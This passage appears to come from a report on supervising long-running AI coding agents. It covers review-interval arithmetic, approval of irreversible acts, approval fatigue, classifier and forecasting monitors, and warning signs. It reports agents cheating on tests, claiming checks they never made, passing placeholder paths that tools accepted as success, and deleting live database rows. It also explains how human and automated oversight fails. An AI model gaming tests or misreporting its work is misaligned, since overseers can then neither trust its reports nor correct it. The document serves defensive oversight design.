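Let C be the hours each review takes, M the average hours of work between fatal errors, and τ the hours of work between reviews, with work measured in human time. Reviews then cost C/τ hours for every hour of work. An error occurs on average halfway between two reviews and wastes τ/2 hours of work, which adds τ/(2M). The total cost per hour of work is

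C/τ + τ/(2M)

and it is lowest when

τ = √(2CM)

If the agent's failure rate stays constant throughout a task, its 12-hour time horizon is also its half-life. The average time between failures is longer, at 12/ln 2, or about 17.3 hours, because some runs last much longer than 12 hours. If each review takes ten minutes, the best interval between reviews is √(2 × 1/6 × 17.3), or about 2.4 hours of work, measured by how long it would take a human.

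For the eight-hour migration, this means three reviews along the way and one at the end. Reviews and repeated work together take about 14% of the hours, or a little over an hour. The interval doesn't need to be exact, since halving or doubling it increases this time by only a quarter. The next table shows how the interval changes with the half-life and the length of the review.

| Half-life | Time per review | Best interval | Cost of reviews and repeated work |
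|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 hours (OpenAI's real work in October) | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 32% |
| 12 hours | 10 minutes | 2.4 hours | 14% |
| 12 hours | 30 minutes | 4.2 hours | 24% |
| 120 hours (after a year of fast growth) | 10 minutes | 7.6 hours | 4% |

The rule makes several assumptions that may not hold for agents, including that errors are equally likely at any point in a task. Wang and colleagues found that faults tend to arise early, which is a reason to hold the first review as soon as the agent has written its conversion rules. If the chance of an error rises during a task, as Zhao's analysis suggests, later reviews should come closer together.

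The rule also assumes that a review finds every error. If each review caught only 80% of the errors present, the best interval would fall to about two hours. At 50%, it would fall to about 1.4 hours. The firm would also need to keep older checkpoints, because the latest one might already contain an error that the review missed. Even these figures are optimistic, since an engineer who misses a wrong amount once may well miss it again.

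The largest uncertainty is how much time to count for each hour of lost work. The formula counts an hour of the engineer's time, but the agent can redo in about five minutes what would take a person an hour. If those five minutes were the whole loss, the best interval between reviews would be about 8.3 hours, so a single review at the end of the migration would be enough. If an engineer also had to spend 12 minutes sorting out each lost hour, the best interval would be about 4.5 hours. The 2.4-hour interval suits jobs where mistakes take about as much effort to repair as the original work.

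### Approval before irreversible acts

The formula also assumes that the firm can undo whatever went wrong since the last checkpoint. But the firm can't take back an invoice that a customer has read, or recover a record once its only copy is gone.

Suppose the migration ends with two irreversible acts, deleting the old records and sending the first invoices from the new system. If each has a 1% chance of causing damage that takes 200 hours to deal with, the expected loss is four hours. Reviewing the work every ten minutes would reveal the damage sooner but wouldn't prevent it. An engineer who checked both acts beforehand and caught 80% of the mistakes would cut the expected loss to 48 minutes. If each check took ten minutes, the engineer would spend 20 minutes to save more than three hours on average.

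Irreversible actions are rare enough for a person to check them all. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions. At that rate, a 300-step run would need two or three approvals. An AI classified the actions, some of which may have been simulated.

Asking a person to approve every step works badly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many requests stop paying attention to them. Claude Code users were approving 93% of requests at the time. The figure was 97% by August, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026).

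Many of those approvals were probably correct, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers to do programming work without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier judges each action, blocked 89%. ITmedia reports that the testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

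The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone. A person who clicks through routine requests therefore adds almost nothing to a good classifier.

The result also suggests that the 80% in the migration example may be too high. If the engineer caught only 17% of mistakes, approval would reduce the expected loss from four hours to 3.3. To catch more, the engineer should see exactly which records the agent will delete, confirm that a backup exists and look at a sample of invoices before approving. An engineer might do much better than the testers, because they had no stake in the files and Anthropic didn't test rare approvals by someone responsible for the data. Anthropic has made auto mode the default on several plans, but still advises people to review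 high-risk changes, such as those to live systems.

### Monitoring the run

Automatic monitors can read far more than a person can. In the Fermat run, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions offline. In Claude Code's auto mode, an agent whose action is blocked looks for a safer approach or asks the user. If it can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again.

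Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use by rescoring sessions from May and June that its safety monitoring had flagged. ITmedia reports that serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

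Most monitors judge an action by what has already happened, so they can miss a step that does harm only later. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor called Vanguard to anticipate such harm. In their example, an agent sets up graphics software that depends on a particular driver. Many steps later, it prepares to install a newer driver for another job, which would break the earlier set-up. The update is harmless on its own, so the monitor has to connect it with the earlier work to see the problem.

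Before each step, Vanguard reads the user's request and the record so far, writes a short forecast of what could follow, and uses it to judge whether the run is safe. Xiong and colleagues trained it on 75,180 examples from simulated runs, labelled by GPT-5.5. Training rewarded forecasts both for matching what happened next and for leading to the right verdict.

The researchers tested Vanguard on four benchmarks, which mostly cover attacks on agents and risky requests. The harmful outcome occurred in an average of 39.7% of tests with no monitor, 23.0% with six other defences and 7.1% with Vanguard. The study's main result is the difference of 15.9 percentage points between Vanguard and the average of the other defences. Some of those defences were weak, and Vanguard's lead over the best of them was about nine points.

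The gain was largest on LPS-Bench, a test of planning in long computer tasks, where Vanguard reduced the rate from 84.2% to 7.5%. A version trained without forecasting reduced it only to 21.1%, so forecasting seems to account for some of the improvement. Giving Vanguard the true future instead of its own forecast lowered the rate from 7.5% to 5.3%. Agents with Vanguard completed as many harmless tasks as agents with no monitor, but the researchers measured this on only one benchmark. The results don't show how well Vanguard would work over several days, when a cautious monitor would have many more chances to interrupt good work.

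People still monitor agents, but how they do it changes with experience. Anthropic found in early 2026 that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to approve fewer individual actions and step in when something looks wrong. Users also let the agent work longer, with the longest 0.1% of turns growing from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

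The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The 2019 change in negative amounts is an example of such context, and the firm can avoid an interruption by writing it down beforehand. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

One person can't watch a large team in this way. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is sufficient. In the Fermat run, 1,000 agents working for 28.7 hours could have produced more than three years of continuous activity. Human review mattered less there because a computer checked every step of the proof. Anthropic reports that in an earlier 11-day version of the project, people only occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. No program can check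 a billing migration that completely, so the firm has to supervise its agents more closely.

Containment can also make monitoring harder. Anthropic ran its Cowork product in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, and found that customers' security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Administrators could export event logs afterwards, but this didn't let them watch the agent live. A firm should check that its monitoring system will have access to the agent's actions before it isolates the agent.

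### Letting the agent stop and report

An agent that finds a job impossible needs an alternative to pretending it has finished. The instructions should say that an incomplete result with an honest explanation is acceptable, and the harness shouldn't automatically make the agent try again. Permission alone may not be enough, since a single sentence about passing the tests still led many of Vaid's agents to cheat.

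Agents already stop on their own fairly often. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and because it lacked a password or other access (12%). This suggests Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

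Someone also has to respond when an agent is unsure. In 14 of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent expressed doubt, for example by writing "please verify", and nobody acted on it. If the migration agent can't tell whether a negative amount is a refund, the harness should pause the conversion and send the question to a named engineer. The agent's report should list which tables it has finished, what it tried and what information it still needs.

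### Signs that supervision is failing

A reviewer who approves almost everything within seconds is one warning sign. The firm can test for this much as Anthropic did, by occasionally replacing the text of a request with an obviously dangerous command and making sure that approving it does nothing. If engineers approve the command, the firm should send them fewer requests and explain each one better.

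Another sign is a report that claims more than the log supports. Some of the agents in Wang and colleagues' study reported checks they had never made. Others gave a tool a placeholder, such as "path_to_local_copy", instead of a file's location, and the tool reported success. If the migration agent reports that it compared 50 invoices, the log should contain the comparison. The firm can require the agent to link each claim to the command that supports it, then have an engineer rerun a few of those commands. In 20 of the 95 failures, the annotator judged that recording where each fact came from would have been the most direct remedy.

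A fall in interventions is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that the agent has earned more trust or that people are watching less closely. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so the added trust looks justified. If engineers had instead found more mistakes after the runs, poor oversight would be the more likely explanation.

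Supervision can also fail when an agent works faster than people can review its work. At the migration's speed, an agent takes 12 minutes to do work that would take a person 2.4 hours, and each review takes ten minutes. One engineer can just keep up with one agent, but with two agents, unreviewed work piles up from the start. The harness should pause an agent at each checkpoint until someone has reviewed the work, even though the agent will then spend almost half its time waiting.
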